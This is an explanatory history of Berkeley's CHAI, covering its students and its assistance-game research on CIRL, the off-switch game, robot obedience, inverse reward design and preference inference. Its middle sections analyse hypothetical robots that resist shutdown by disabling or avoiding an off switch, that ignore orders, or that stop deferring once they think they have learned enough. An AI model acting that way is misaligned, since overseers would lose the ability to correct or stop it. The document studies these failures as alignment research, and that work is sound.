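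If Filan did enter in 2016, he applied the previous winter, before CHAI was announced, so its name cannot have attracted him. The public arguments of Russell, who became his supervisor, may well have done so.

Filan (2021) recalls that long conversations with Hadfield-Menell in the first couple of years of his doctorate helped shape how he saw research on existential risk from AI. According to his early CHAI profile, Filan was then comparing the task of building an AI that serves its user with that of writing a contract to pay somebody for work. This is the principal–agent problem, which Hadfield-Menell had met in his economics course, so some of their conversations may have been about it.

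Adam Gleave's case is less clear. He entered in 2017, so he applied in the first admissions season after CHAI's launch and could have chosen Berkeley because of it. He came from a master's degree in the machine learning group at Cambridge, and CHAI's biography of him mentions no safety work before Berkeley. According to CHAI's *News* (2018), he presented two papers on learning reward functions at a workshop in Stockholm in July 2018. Such a quick start would be natural for a student who arrived interested in safety, but one who became interested in his first term could also have managed it, particularly with more experienced co-authors.

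Some evidence suggests that more applicants of this kind came later. Several CHAI professors sat on the admissions committee of Berkeley AI Research (BAIR), the university's larger AI laboratory. Russell reported in 2020, without giving figures, that the committee had noticed a growing number of applicants who mentioned CHAI in their statements. Applicants tailor their statements to the professors who will read them, so some of the increase may be due only to CHAI becoming better known.

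### Undergraduates and interns

Micah Carroll earned a statistics degree at Berkeley in 2019 and stayed on at CHAI as a doctoral student, according to Russell's *CHAI Progress Report* (2022). That year he was also first author of a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, on whether machines cooperate better with people if they have learned from human data. Shah, who had changed fields two years earlier, was second author, and the other five included Griffiths, Abbeel and Dragan.

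Internships did not always lead to a Berkeley doctorate. Steven Wang was a Berkeley undergraduate who worked with Dragan and Fisac on predicting how people will move. He then interned at CHAI under Hadfield-Menell and worked there as a research engineer from 2018 to 2021. Sören Mindermann, apparently also an intern, was first author on the 2018 workshop paper *Active Inverse Reward Design*, with Shah, Gleave and Hadfield-Menell as co-authors. CHAI's directory does not list him among its former doctoral students.

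Wang's internship work and Mindermann's paper both extended *Inverse Reward Design*, which Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues had published in 2017. This suggests that interns took on follow-up problems that the doctoral students didn't have time for and that were small enough to finish in a few months.

CHAI's interns also met people who approached the subject differently. One weekend in August 2018, they joined interns from MIRI for a workshop on conceptual foundations and open problems. It was the second such workshop.

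### What it meant to be a CHAI student

Students belonged to CHAI by having an adviser there, coming to its meetings or writing papers with its members. Nobody formally enrolled, so it is hard to say exactly who counted as a CHAI student.

Dorsa Sadigh is the best example. She earned her bachelor's degree at Berkeley, began her doctorate there in 2012, and worked in the lab of Shankar Sastry, who was not one of CHAI's founders. She came into contact with CHAI by working with Dragan to bring models of people into her research, and she finished in 2017, within about a year of the launch. Russell nevertheless puts her first among CHAI's alumni and credits her with 33 papers on its topics since July 2016. He defines alumni as students with significant training from CHAI "or CHAI PIs" (its principal investigators), so any student who had worked closely with Dragan or Abbeel could qualify.

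The formal training for those who took part had four elements, and Russell says undergraduates and interns had access to all of them.

Students could get advice from Russell, Dragan, Abbeel, the center's research scientist Critch, affiliated faculty, and older graduate students. Hadfield-Menell, Shah and Chan each had at least two professors as official advisers, which offered some protection if one of them was away or ran short of funding.

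There were two seminars a week, one technical and one interdisciplinary. Speakers at the technical seminar included Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who had thought about advanced AI for many years, and Michael Littman of Brown University, a leading mainstream reinforcement learning researcher. Students heard from people who disagreed about how serious the risks of AI were and what to do about them.

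Students could also take CHAI's courses or help to teach them. After the courses of 2016 and 2018, Russell taught a third in spring 2020, Foundations for Beneficial AI, with the philosophers Lara Buchak and Wesley Holliday and the economist Shachar Kariv. Its main subject was how to make decisions on behalf of many people who want different things, as a household robot must when family members disagree about dinner. The graduate students who helped to design and run these courses consistently said that the work helped them understand the field better.

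Finally, they selected and supervised the interns. The supervisors told Russell that this taught them to manage people and advanced their own research.

CHAI's graduate students thought the informal side mattered more. They valued mentoring one another, arguing productively, being free to choose research for moral reasons, and working beside the rest of BAIR. CHAI had chosen to locate itself inside BAIR's new 14,000-square-foot space in Berkeley Way West, where a student working on assistance games could sit a few desks from someone who specialized in training neural networks. The students' professor reported these opinions to donors, so the account is probably somewhat favorable. Filan's memory of his talks with Hadfield-Menell independently supports at least one of them.

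The pandemic closed the shared space in 2020, so the students who started that autumn, the largest group CHAI had taken, began without the part of the training that earlier students had rated most highly.

### How many there were

In September 2020, CHAI had roughly 25 doctoral students in a group of about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers. A record six of the students had just joined to study with Russell and Dragan.

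If the six students who joined in 2020 were the most ever in one year, at most five joined in each of 2017, 2018 and 2019, for a maximum of 21 over the four years. If the total of 25 included the new arrivals, at least four of those students must have been connected with CHAI since 2016. Attendance at the annual workshop grew fivefold between 2017 and 2020, but it measured interest across the field rather than the size of the center.

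The figure of roughly 25 doctoral students in Russell's 2022 report is reprinted from 2020. The passage repeats the earlier one word for word, including the 18 affiliated faculty, even though CHAI had added eight affiliates in the meantime.

Other details in the same document allow a rough update. CHAI gained eight graduate students between the middle of 2020 and the end of 2021. If these included the record six, only two joined in 2021. The report also says six students completed their doctorates over the same period, but one of the six jobs it lists for them, at Oregon State University, went to Karthika Mohan, who was a postdoc, which leaves five. Adding two to Russell's count of 25 and subtracting five gives about 22 doctoral students at the end of 2021. His count was rounded, and one or two of the five may have left before he made it, so the true number could easily have been 24. Either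 way, CHAI's doctoral group had probably stopped growing by the end of 2021.

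## 2016 to 2017: the theory of assistance games

CHAI became known for a theory that was developed before most of these students arrived. Its core is in four papers from 2016 and 2017, about machines that work for a person but have incomplete information about that person's goals. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell worked on all four, Abbeel on three and Milli on two. The first paper came out in June 2016, two months before the center opened, so the launch grant cannot have prompted it.

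### One reward function for two players

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) begins with two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that infers its owner's reward function and adopts it as its own will learn that she wants coffee in the morning, and then try to get coffee for itself. Second, the method assumes that she makes her coffee as efficiently as possible, as if no robot were watching, but someone teaching the robot would slow down, explain the steps and show it where she keeps the spare beans.

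Their alternative was **cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL)**, a game in which a human and a robot share one reward function that only the human knows at the start. Researchers now usually call such a game an **assistance game** because, according to *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, "cooperative" already had another meaning in game theory. In his interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell used the newer term broadly enough to cover two of the later papers.

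Formally, a CIRL game is a tuple

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle.$$

| Symbol | Meaning | In the household example |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | The possible states of the world | What is in the fridge and where the cat is |
| $A^H$, $A^R$ | The actions open to the human and to the robot | She can stroke the cat; it can shop or cook |
| $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ | The probability of each next state, given the current one and both actions | The chance that the shop has eggs |
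| $\Theta$ | The possible values of a reward parameter $\theta$, which only the human sees | How much she values the cat |
| $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ | The reward that both players receive | How good the evening is for an owner with that $\theta$ |
| $P_0(s, \theta)$ | The prior, a probability for each starting state and parameter | Most owners love their cats |
| $\gamma$ | The discount factor, from 0 to 1 | Dinner tonight counts for more than dinner next week |

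Chance draws a starting state and a value of $\theta$ from the prior, and the human is told $\theta$. On each turn both players see the state, choose their actions, and then see what the other did. They share the same reward, but the robot never observes it and has to work out $\theta$ from the human's behavior. The human therefore has a reason to behave informatively, even though no separate rule requires her to teach or the robot to learn. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) gives this incentive as the reason the name includes the word "cooperative".

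CIRL removes the worry Russell raised in 2014 about who defines the reward signal. The designer must still supply the prior and a model of how people with each $\theta$ behave. The main objections to the theory concern these two inputs.

### Turning two players into one

When two players each have private information, the best joint plan is usually very hard to compute, because each must allow for what the other may have seen. A CIRL game is easier because the only private information is $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this by replacing the two players with an imaginary coordinator, who sees what both players see but does not know $\theta$.

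On each turn the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule $\delta$, which lists an action for every possible $\theta$. For example, the rule might tell her to stroke the cat if she loves it and ignore it if she doesn't. She looks up her own $\theta$ and acts. The coordinator sees her action $a$ and updates its belief $b$ about $\theta$:

$$b'(\theta) \propto \begin{cases} b(\theta) & \text{if } \delta(\theta) = a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

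If she strokes the cat, the coordinator rules out every $\theta$ for which the rule told her to ignore it.

The coordinator now faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent that cannot see the whole situation. The possible situations are the pairs $(s, \theta)$, so a house with 100 states and five possible reward parameters gives 500 situations. The best plan depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$, so the robot does not need to remember how it came to hold that belief.

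The simplification adds computation, because the coordinator must choose among rules as well as actions. If the human has ten possible actions and $\theta$ has five possible values, the coordinator must consider $10^5 = 100{,}000$ rules on every turn. A faster method in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later made larger games solvable. The proof also assumes that both players follow the coordinator's plan, though the paper that presents it acknowledges that nobody can program a person to do that.

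### Why an expert can be a poor teacher

The same paper shows that a human who simply does her task well is not always the best teacher. In its example, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

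Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so she very slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth $2 \times 0.51 = 1.02$. The robot concludes that $\theta$ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples worth 45.9. The total is 46.92.

If she makes one of each instead, she earns only 1. But a robot that expects expert behavior infers that she values the two equally, so it makes 50 of each, worth 50, which brings the total to 51. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

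More generally, making two staples leads to a total of $92(1-\theta)$ and making one of each leads to 51, so the mixed pair is better once $\theta$ exceeds $41/92$, or about 0.446. By symmetry, it remains better up to $51/92$, or about 0.554. A robot that knows she reasons this way will infer from the mixed pair that $\theta$ lies in that range. The average is still 0.5, so the robot still makes 50 of each, and neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

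Expert behavior can also be ambiguous. Suppose a robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want tea specifically or to be happy with either tea or coffee. She makes tea. Someone who wants tea would always do this, and someone happy with either would do it half the time, so the robot's belief that she specifically wants tea rises only to two-thirds. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that the robot's confidence is limited in this way whenever the best actions for one goal are a subset of the best actions for another.

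Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot moving around a grid. A program playing the human steered the robot for the first half of the game, and then the robot acted alone, using what it had inferred. The expert version of the program went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there. The teaching version also visited other rewarding places, so the robot learned about them too.

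Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot lost less reward after the teaching demonstrations, whether the reward depended on three or ten features of the grid. It also learned best when it expected the human to be fairly competent but not perfect. These results show that teaching helps when the teacher knows how the robot learns, as the simulated human did. The experiment involved no people, and a real owner might not know how the robot learns.

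### The off-switch game

A robot told to fetch coffee could resist shutdown without any survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. In 2015 Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-authors studied whether a designer could adjust a machine's goals so that it would accept shutdown. They called a machine that accepts correction **corrigible**. Their best result was a machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

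In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried a different approach, in which the robot is uncertain about its goal and treats a human's use of the switch as evidence about that goal. The robot is considering an action of unknown value $U$ to the human. It can act at once, which includes disabling the switch, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer by telling the human its plan and letting her decide.

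Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +60 or −40. Acting at once yields on average

$$0.5 \times 60 + 0.5 \times (-40) = 10.$$

A perfectly rational human allows the action when it is worth +60 and presses the switch when it is worth −40. Deferring to her therefore yields

$$0.5 \times 60 + 0.5 \times 0 = 30.$$

The robot gains 20 by leaving the switch alone. It has no reason to switch itself off either, since that yields 0.

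Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whichever value the action has. Deferring then yields

$$0.5 \times 60(1-e) + 0.5 \times (-40)e = 30 - 50e.$$

Deferring beats acting at once only when $e$ is below 0.4. If she decides by tossing a coin, deferring yields 5, so the robot does better by ignoring her.

The paper uses a gentler model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability that she allows the action is

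$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where this $e$ is the mathematical constant and a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable human. At $\beta = 40$ she wrongly stops the good action 18 per cent of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 27 per cent of the time. Deferring is still worth about 19.

The robot's confidence matters as much as the human's reliability. If the robot assigns probability $p$ to the +60 outcome, and $p$ is high enough for acting to beat switching off, deferring is better only when her error rate is below

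$$\frac{40(1-p)}{60p + 40(1-p)}.$$

| Robot's probability of +60 | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 30 | 40% |
| 80% | 40 | 48 | 14% |
| 95% | 55 | 57 | 3.4% |
| 100% | 60 | 60 | 0% |

A robot that is certain of an action's value gains nothing by deferring to a human. If it is sure the action is worth +60, acting yields 60, while deferring yields 60 with a perfect human and $60(1-e)$ with a fallible one. If it is sure the action is worth −40, it can switch itself off and get 0, the same as it would get by deferring to a perfect human.

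For a robot whose belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the gain from deferring is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ measures how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow an action as its value rises, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if the switch were triggered at random, for example by lightning. The other term is what the robot gains from the information in her decision, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty.

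The theory does not recommend that robots defer to everyone. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. A designer also can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it defer more and achieve less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

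Later work tested how far the result extends. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers every possible belief and every pattern of human error, and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that both players see the same facts. Even a robot assisting a perfectly rational human may then avoid shutdown. For example, the robot may know that a strange-looking action is safe but expect the human, who doesn't know this, to switch it off.

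### When a robot should disobey

The off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty as given, but in practice a robot would have to learn from what people tell it to do. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives an order on every turn and decides whether to follow it. They measured obedience as the probability that it follows the order. The robot's autonomy advantage is the average extra reward it earns by using its own judgement:

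$$\mathbb{E}[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{human's order})].$$

An obedient robot does exactly as well as the human's orders, so a robot can do better only by sometimes disobeying. If its model of the human is correct, the best robot does at least as well on average as an obedient one, and it obeys every order if and only if the human never makes a mistake. As it learns her preferences, it ends up following only the orders that are best for her. A less reliable human leaves the robot more room to improve on her orders, but those orders also carry less information, so the robot takes longer to learn.

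Most of the paper's simulations gave the robot ten actions to choose from, with ten features that mattered to the human. The researchers then gave the robot an incorrect model of those features. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be but still ended up with the full advantage. A robot whose model left out relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed.

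Suppose, for example, that a robot judges shops by a weighted sum of distance and price. One shop is near and cheap, another is far and expensive, and a third is exactly halfway between them in both distance and price. The robot's owner sends it to the third shop because only that shop sells bread her son can eat. No choice of weights makes the third shop the best, so a robot that considers only distance and price will never follow the order.

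Milli and her co-authors used this failure as a warning sign. Their robot first obeys every order for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the simulation. For each order, it finds the preferences that best explain that order alone and checks whether it would have obeyed based on them. A robot with the right features nearly always would have. If it often would not have, it is probably missing features, so it keeps obeying. In the simulation, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

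The check uses maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the preferences that make the orders most probable and ignores the prior. A robot using this method is at least as obedient to a first order as one using any other estimate the paper considers. Its actions also stay the same if it makes a wrong assumption about how error-prone the human is, because the assumption rescales all the estimated preferences equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. The same mistake can change the actions of a robot using the theoretically optimal method.

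Milli and colleagues thought a robot's model of human preferences would almost certainly be wrong. They wrote that "the autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret" and recommended that robots err on the side of obedience for now. By May 2017, CHAI researchers had raised the problem of misspecification and proposed a partial remedy.

### A robot with a bug

Four months later, Carey (2017) argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that this was not enough, because people most need an off switch when the robot has a design error, and such an error can also remove the robot's reason to respect the switch. MIRI funded the work.

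In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe task worth 1 and a risky task that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer has written a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot values the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty robot always takes the risky task, whatever the human tells it. In 5 per cent of all cases, the robot is faulty and the task is harmful, which lowers the expected value by $0.05 \times 50 = 2.5$. The remaining cases are worth at most 2 each, so the robot is not worth running.

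An off switch partway through the risky task does not help if the robot decides whether to obey, because the faulty robot expects a reward for continuing and ignores the instruction. If the designer makes the switch work regardless of the robot's calculations, the human can ask for the safe task and press the switch whenever the robot starts the risky one. She then earns 1 in 90 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9.

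But a robot that can foresee the switch may avoid getting into a position where she can press it. Carey considered rewarding the robot for shutting down, but if the reward is large enough, even a robot that is working properly shuts itself down and does nothing useful. If the reward equals what the robot would have earned by continuing, trivial details decide the outcome. The robot accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch would slightly reduce its total reward, and avoids the switch if doing so would slightly increase it, perhaps because it can reuse the switch's parts.

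None of this contradicts the earlier theorems, which assume that the robot draws correct conclusions about what the human wants. The one-in-ten error rate is just an illustration, and it matters less than the fact that the off switch fails in exactly the cases that call for it. Carey raised a similar objection to Milli's trial period. If a robot's software records a good action and a bad one as the same action, the robot will predict the human's orders perfectly, pass the test, and then do the bad one.

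Carey wanted a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could check separately and that would work even if much else in the robot was wrong. He did not reject CHAI's framework, and thought describing such a system within it was quite feasible.

### Treating the reward function as evidence

A programmer can also write a bug-free reward function that leaves something out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the situations she had in mind.

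Suppose the designer of the dinner-cooking robot tested it only in kitchens with plenty of food. A penalty for harming the cat would have made no difference to the robot's behavior there. The robot therefore cannot conclude from the missing penalty that the designer doesn't care about the cat.

To make this precise, let $w$ be the weights the designer truly places on the features of an outcome, and $\tilde{w}$ the weights she wrote down. Let $\tilde{\phi}$ be the average features that result when a robot follows $\tilde{w}$ in the training environment. The method assumes that she is more likely to write down weights that work well there by her true standards:

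$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w) \propto \exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi}).$$

In this formula, a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer a range of possible $w$ from $\tilde{w}$. If no cat ever came to harm in the training kitchen, weights with a large penalty for harming a cat explain the designer's choice as well as weights with no such penalty.

This uncertainty doesn't change the robot's behavior if the robot maximizes average reward, because the average of many reward functions is another reward function. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors therefore made the robot cautious. It samples possible weights and chooses the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample.

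They tested it in a grid world called Lavaland, where the designer wanted a robot to reach a target quickly, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. In the test maps, some of each was replaced with lava, which the designer had forgotten about, so that lava covered 5 per cent of the ground. They compared a robot using the method with one that took the written reward function literally, and measured how often each entered lava.

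In the simplest version, the robot could recognize lava but had no instruction about it. In another, it had two sensors that always gave matching readings in training, but only one of them registered lava as the target. In the hardest versions, the robot had no label for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square.

The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one. Both did worse when software first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the software was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make, because it had to work out both the designer's wishes and how unsure to be about them from the sorted terrain. The researchers had compared several kinds of cautious planning on the two easier versions and kept the one that worked best, which may have made the final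 results look somewhat better than they should.

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, so the researchers thought the robot would eventually need to ask its designer questions. They also admitted that the method cannot work well unless the reward functions the robot considers include one close to the true one. They had assumed that designers make random mistakes, but a real designer may make the same mistake every time. They planned to study such mistakes in experiments with people.

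### A robot that has learned enough

*The Off-Switch Game* ends by acknowledging another limit. In the game, the robot can learn about its goal only by seeing whether the human presses the switch. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide.

In the earlier example, suppose the robot can disable the switch and then find out for certain whether the action is worth +60 or −40, but doing so reduces its payoff by $c$. Its expected payoff is then $30 - c$, compared with $30 - 50e$ if it defers to a human who makes the wrong choice with probability $e$. If she is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the robot does better by investigating whenever $c$ is less than 5.

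In *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that the robot defers because humans know something it doesn't. If their behavior reveals what they know, the robot can learn it by watching them, and then it has no reason to defer. A capable robot would also foresee this and avoid shutdown now so that it is free to act later.

According to Arbital, a robot defers to people only if it expects their choices to reflect the right goal, and in that case it can learn from those choices. A designer therefore can't get the robot to defer by making it believe that it can never learn what people want.

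In the numerical example, the human is better off when the robot investigates by itself, because both players share the reward. Arbital accepts the general point that nobody would need to correct a robot if its learning were sure to end at the right values. The danger comes from a robot that finishes learning and is still wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that is sure people want a universe full of paperclips and is unsure only about the color. It is uncertain about human preferences, as the theory requires, but nothing it learns about colors will make it reconsider the paperclips.

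The argument about deference therefore depends, like Carey's, on whether a designer can give the robot a prior and a model of people that don't rule out the truth. One possible response is to include more possibilities than seem necessary. Milli's simulations support this, since extra features did much less harm than missing ones. Including extra features is easy when there are only ten, but Carey replied that no machine could compute with every possible world and every possible set of values, so designers would have to take shortcuts, and any shortcut might leave out something important.

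Some people at CHAI described the result more cautiously than others. In its progress report, CHAI (2020) summarized it as "machines solving an assistance game allow themselves to be switched off", without stating the conditions. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch, the center's research scientist, and David Krueger accepted Carey's point that a machine may still resist correction if its designers specify its uncertainty badly.

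## 2018 to 2019: experiments on learning what people want

The first obstacle to trying CIRL on anything but tiny examples was the amount of computation it required. With ten human actions and five values of $\theta$, for example, the coordinator had to consider 100,000 rules on every turn. In 2018, Dhruv Malik, Malayandi Palaniappan and four colleagues, including Fisac and Hadfield-Menell, found a way to avoid most of this computation.

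They changed the Bellman update, the step in which a planner values an action by adding its immediate reward to the value of whatever can follow. Because the human knows everything the robot knows, a computer can find her best action for each $\theta$ separately, given any robot plan. That takes $5 \times 10 = 50$ comparisons instead of 100,000, and the answer is still optimal. The saving grows exponentially with the number of possible values of $\theta$. With ten values, the method takes 100 comparisons instead of ten billion.

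The new update also allowed for a human who makes mistakes, because the computer could fill in whatever action a model of human behavior predicted for each $\theta$. It left open which model to use. The usual choice was **Boltzmann rationality**, or noisy rationality, in which a person picks better options more often but not always. If $Q(a)$ is the value of action $a$ to her, she picks it with probability

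$$P(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(a')}}.$$

In one model of human choice, a person who values coffee at 2 and tea at 1 chooses coffee 73 per cent of the time. CHAI's students began testing models like this in 2018 and 2019, first on simulated people and then on real ones.

### Learning a person's biases

Real people also make systematic mistakes. Suppose a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, works through several nights and still misses the deadline. She underestimated the work, as people usually do. A machine designed to account only for random errors can't distinguish this from the opposite explanation, that she overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

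A designer could program the machine to assume a known bias, but assuming the wrong one can do harm. If the machine assumed that the student cares too much about the short term, it might conclude that she enjoys writing all night and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues asked whether a machine could learn how a person plans while also learning what she wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had proved in 2018 that behavior alone isn't enough to determine both. For example, someone who always buys oat milk may love it, or she may hate it and consistently choose what she likes least.

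An extra assumption was therefore necessary, so Shah and his co-authors assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They tried two methods, one that also requires information about what the person wants in some of the tasks, and one that instead assumes the person is close to rational.

Both methods use a neural network that takes a map with rewards marked on it and produces a plan. In the first, the researchers gave the network 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards and adjusted its weights until it planned like the demonstrator. They then froze the weights and adjusted the rewards on 1,000 new maps until the network's plans matched the demonstrator's. In the second, they started with a network that imitated a perfect planner, then adjusted the weights and the rewards together on 8,000 demonstrations with unknown rewards.

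The demonstrators were twelve programs that moved around a 14 by 14 grid in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One program planned perfectly, and one considered only nearby rewards. Another two misjudged how reliably their moves would work, with one overestimating it and the other underestimating it. Two more gave too much weight to the near future, and only one of these accounted for that bias in its later choices when planning. The other six were copies of these with Boltzmann noise added.

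For comparison, the researchers trained the same network to assume a perfect planner or a noisily rational one. They also replaced the network with an exact calculation that assumed near-perfect planning. Each score below is the reward a robot earned by acting on the rewards it had inferred, as a percentage of the best possible reward. The averages for demonstrators with and without noise come from the paper's individual results.

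| Method | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume a perfect planner | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Assume a noisily rational planner | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Learn the planner, some rewards known | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learn the planner, no rewards known | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact calculation, near-perfect planner assumed | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the planner helped, but that planning with an approximate network lost much more than this gained. They based this conclusion on the perfect demonstrator, for which the exact calculation earned 98.1 per cent and the first learning method 86.9. The table supports the conclusion only for demonstrators without noise. When the demonstrators made random errors, the exact calculation earned about half as much as the first learning method.

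The table also shows that learning gained almost nothing over assuming perfection when there was no noise. The researchers suggested that this was because a demonstrator who eventually walks to the best square reveals where it is, whatever biases affected the route. Learning helped most with the two noisy demonstrators that overvalued the near future. The first learning method earned 98.5 and 98.8 per cent with them, compared with 77.3 and 74.5 per cent when assuming noisy rationality.

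The second method began by imitating a perfect planner. When the researchers removed that step, its score fell from 86.4 to 2.6 per cent. So a machine that was given none of the rewards could learn how the demonstrators departed from rationality only if it started from the assumption that they were roughly rational.

No people took part in this study, although Russell later listed it among CHAI's "first forays into assistance games with actual humans". A household robot would also be unlikely to see thousands of demonstrations by one owner. Shah and his colleagues acknowledged that people probably have different biases in different tasks, which would undermine the assumption that both methods share.

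### Evidence from an unbroken vase

Demonstrations take effort, but people also leave evidence of what they want without trying. Suppose a robot enters a house and finds a vase in the middle of a busy hallway. If the owner didn't care about the vase, she would probably have knocked it over by now. The robot can infer that she has been walking around it, even if she forgot to mention the vase in her instructions.

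Suppose a careless owner breaks the vase on one trip in ten and a careful owner never does. The vase has a probability of $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$ of surviving 20 trips by a careless owner. A robot that initially considered both kinds of owner equally likely, and then finds the vase intact, should be 89 per cent sure that its owner is careful. The carpet gives the robot no such evidence, because it looks the same whether or not she likes walking on it.

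Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm. For a given set of reward weights $\theta$, it adds up the probability of every history that could have led to the state $s_0$ in which the robot starts:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta).$$

It then searches for weights that make $s_0$ likely, taking account of a prior. The robot acts on a weighted sum of this inferred reward and the reward its designer wrote down. *Inverse Reward Design* had treated the written reward as evidence, and this method also used the state of the house as evidence.

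The researchers compared it with three alternatives in small grid worlds. One robot followed only the written reward. Another received a penalty for any change to the features it had found at the start. The third received a penalty for making other states harder to reach, which included breaking a vase, because no later action could restore it.

| Test | Written reward only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the state |
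|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase and a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Harvest apples with no written reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep a train powered, as the written reward asks | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Keep a train powered when the written reward omits it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
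| Avoid a vase far from the owner's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot penalized for change broke the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays still. In the apple test, the robot using the new method found two apples in a basket, inferred that the owner wanted apples there, and went to pick more. The method failed in the last test because the owner had never had a reason to go near the vase, so the unbroken vase was no evidence of what she wanted. When the researchers withheld her starting point from the method, it also considered routes that passed the vase, and the robot avoided the vase.

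The method also needs an estimate of how long the owner has been active. If the estimate is too high, the robot still protects the vase, since the vase appears to have survived for longer. But it also infers that someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps doesn't want apples very much.

The researchers designed these tests to show the idea's strengths and weaknesses, so the five successes in six don't show how often it would work in general. They gave the robot a complete model of how its world worked and a handwritten list of the features that might matter. They also assumed that the owner was noisily rational and did not test what happens when she isn't. Even under these conditions, the algorithm would miss preferences that took people no effort to satisfy. For example, it would not infer that people want oxygen in the air, because they did nothing to put it there.

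Dmitrii Krasheninnikov of the University of Amsterdam and Jordan Alexander of Stanford did their work on the paper at Berkeley. Krasheninnikov shared first authorship with Shah.

The original algorithm works only in worlds so small that a computer can go through every possible past. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) used neural networks to simulate backwards instead. Starting from a snapshot, one network predicts the last action and another predicts the state before that action, and the two repeat this to go further back.

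They tested the method on simulated robots, using snapshots of a trained program rather than traces of human activity. From ten snapshots of a running "cheetah", the method learned to run forwards, scoring 6,917, about half the 13,236 of a program trained on the true reward. At running backwards it scored 7,917, while a much simpler method, which ignores the past and rewards the robot for resembling the snapshots, scored 12,829.

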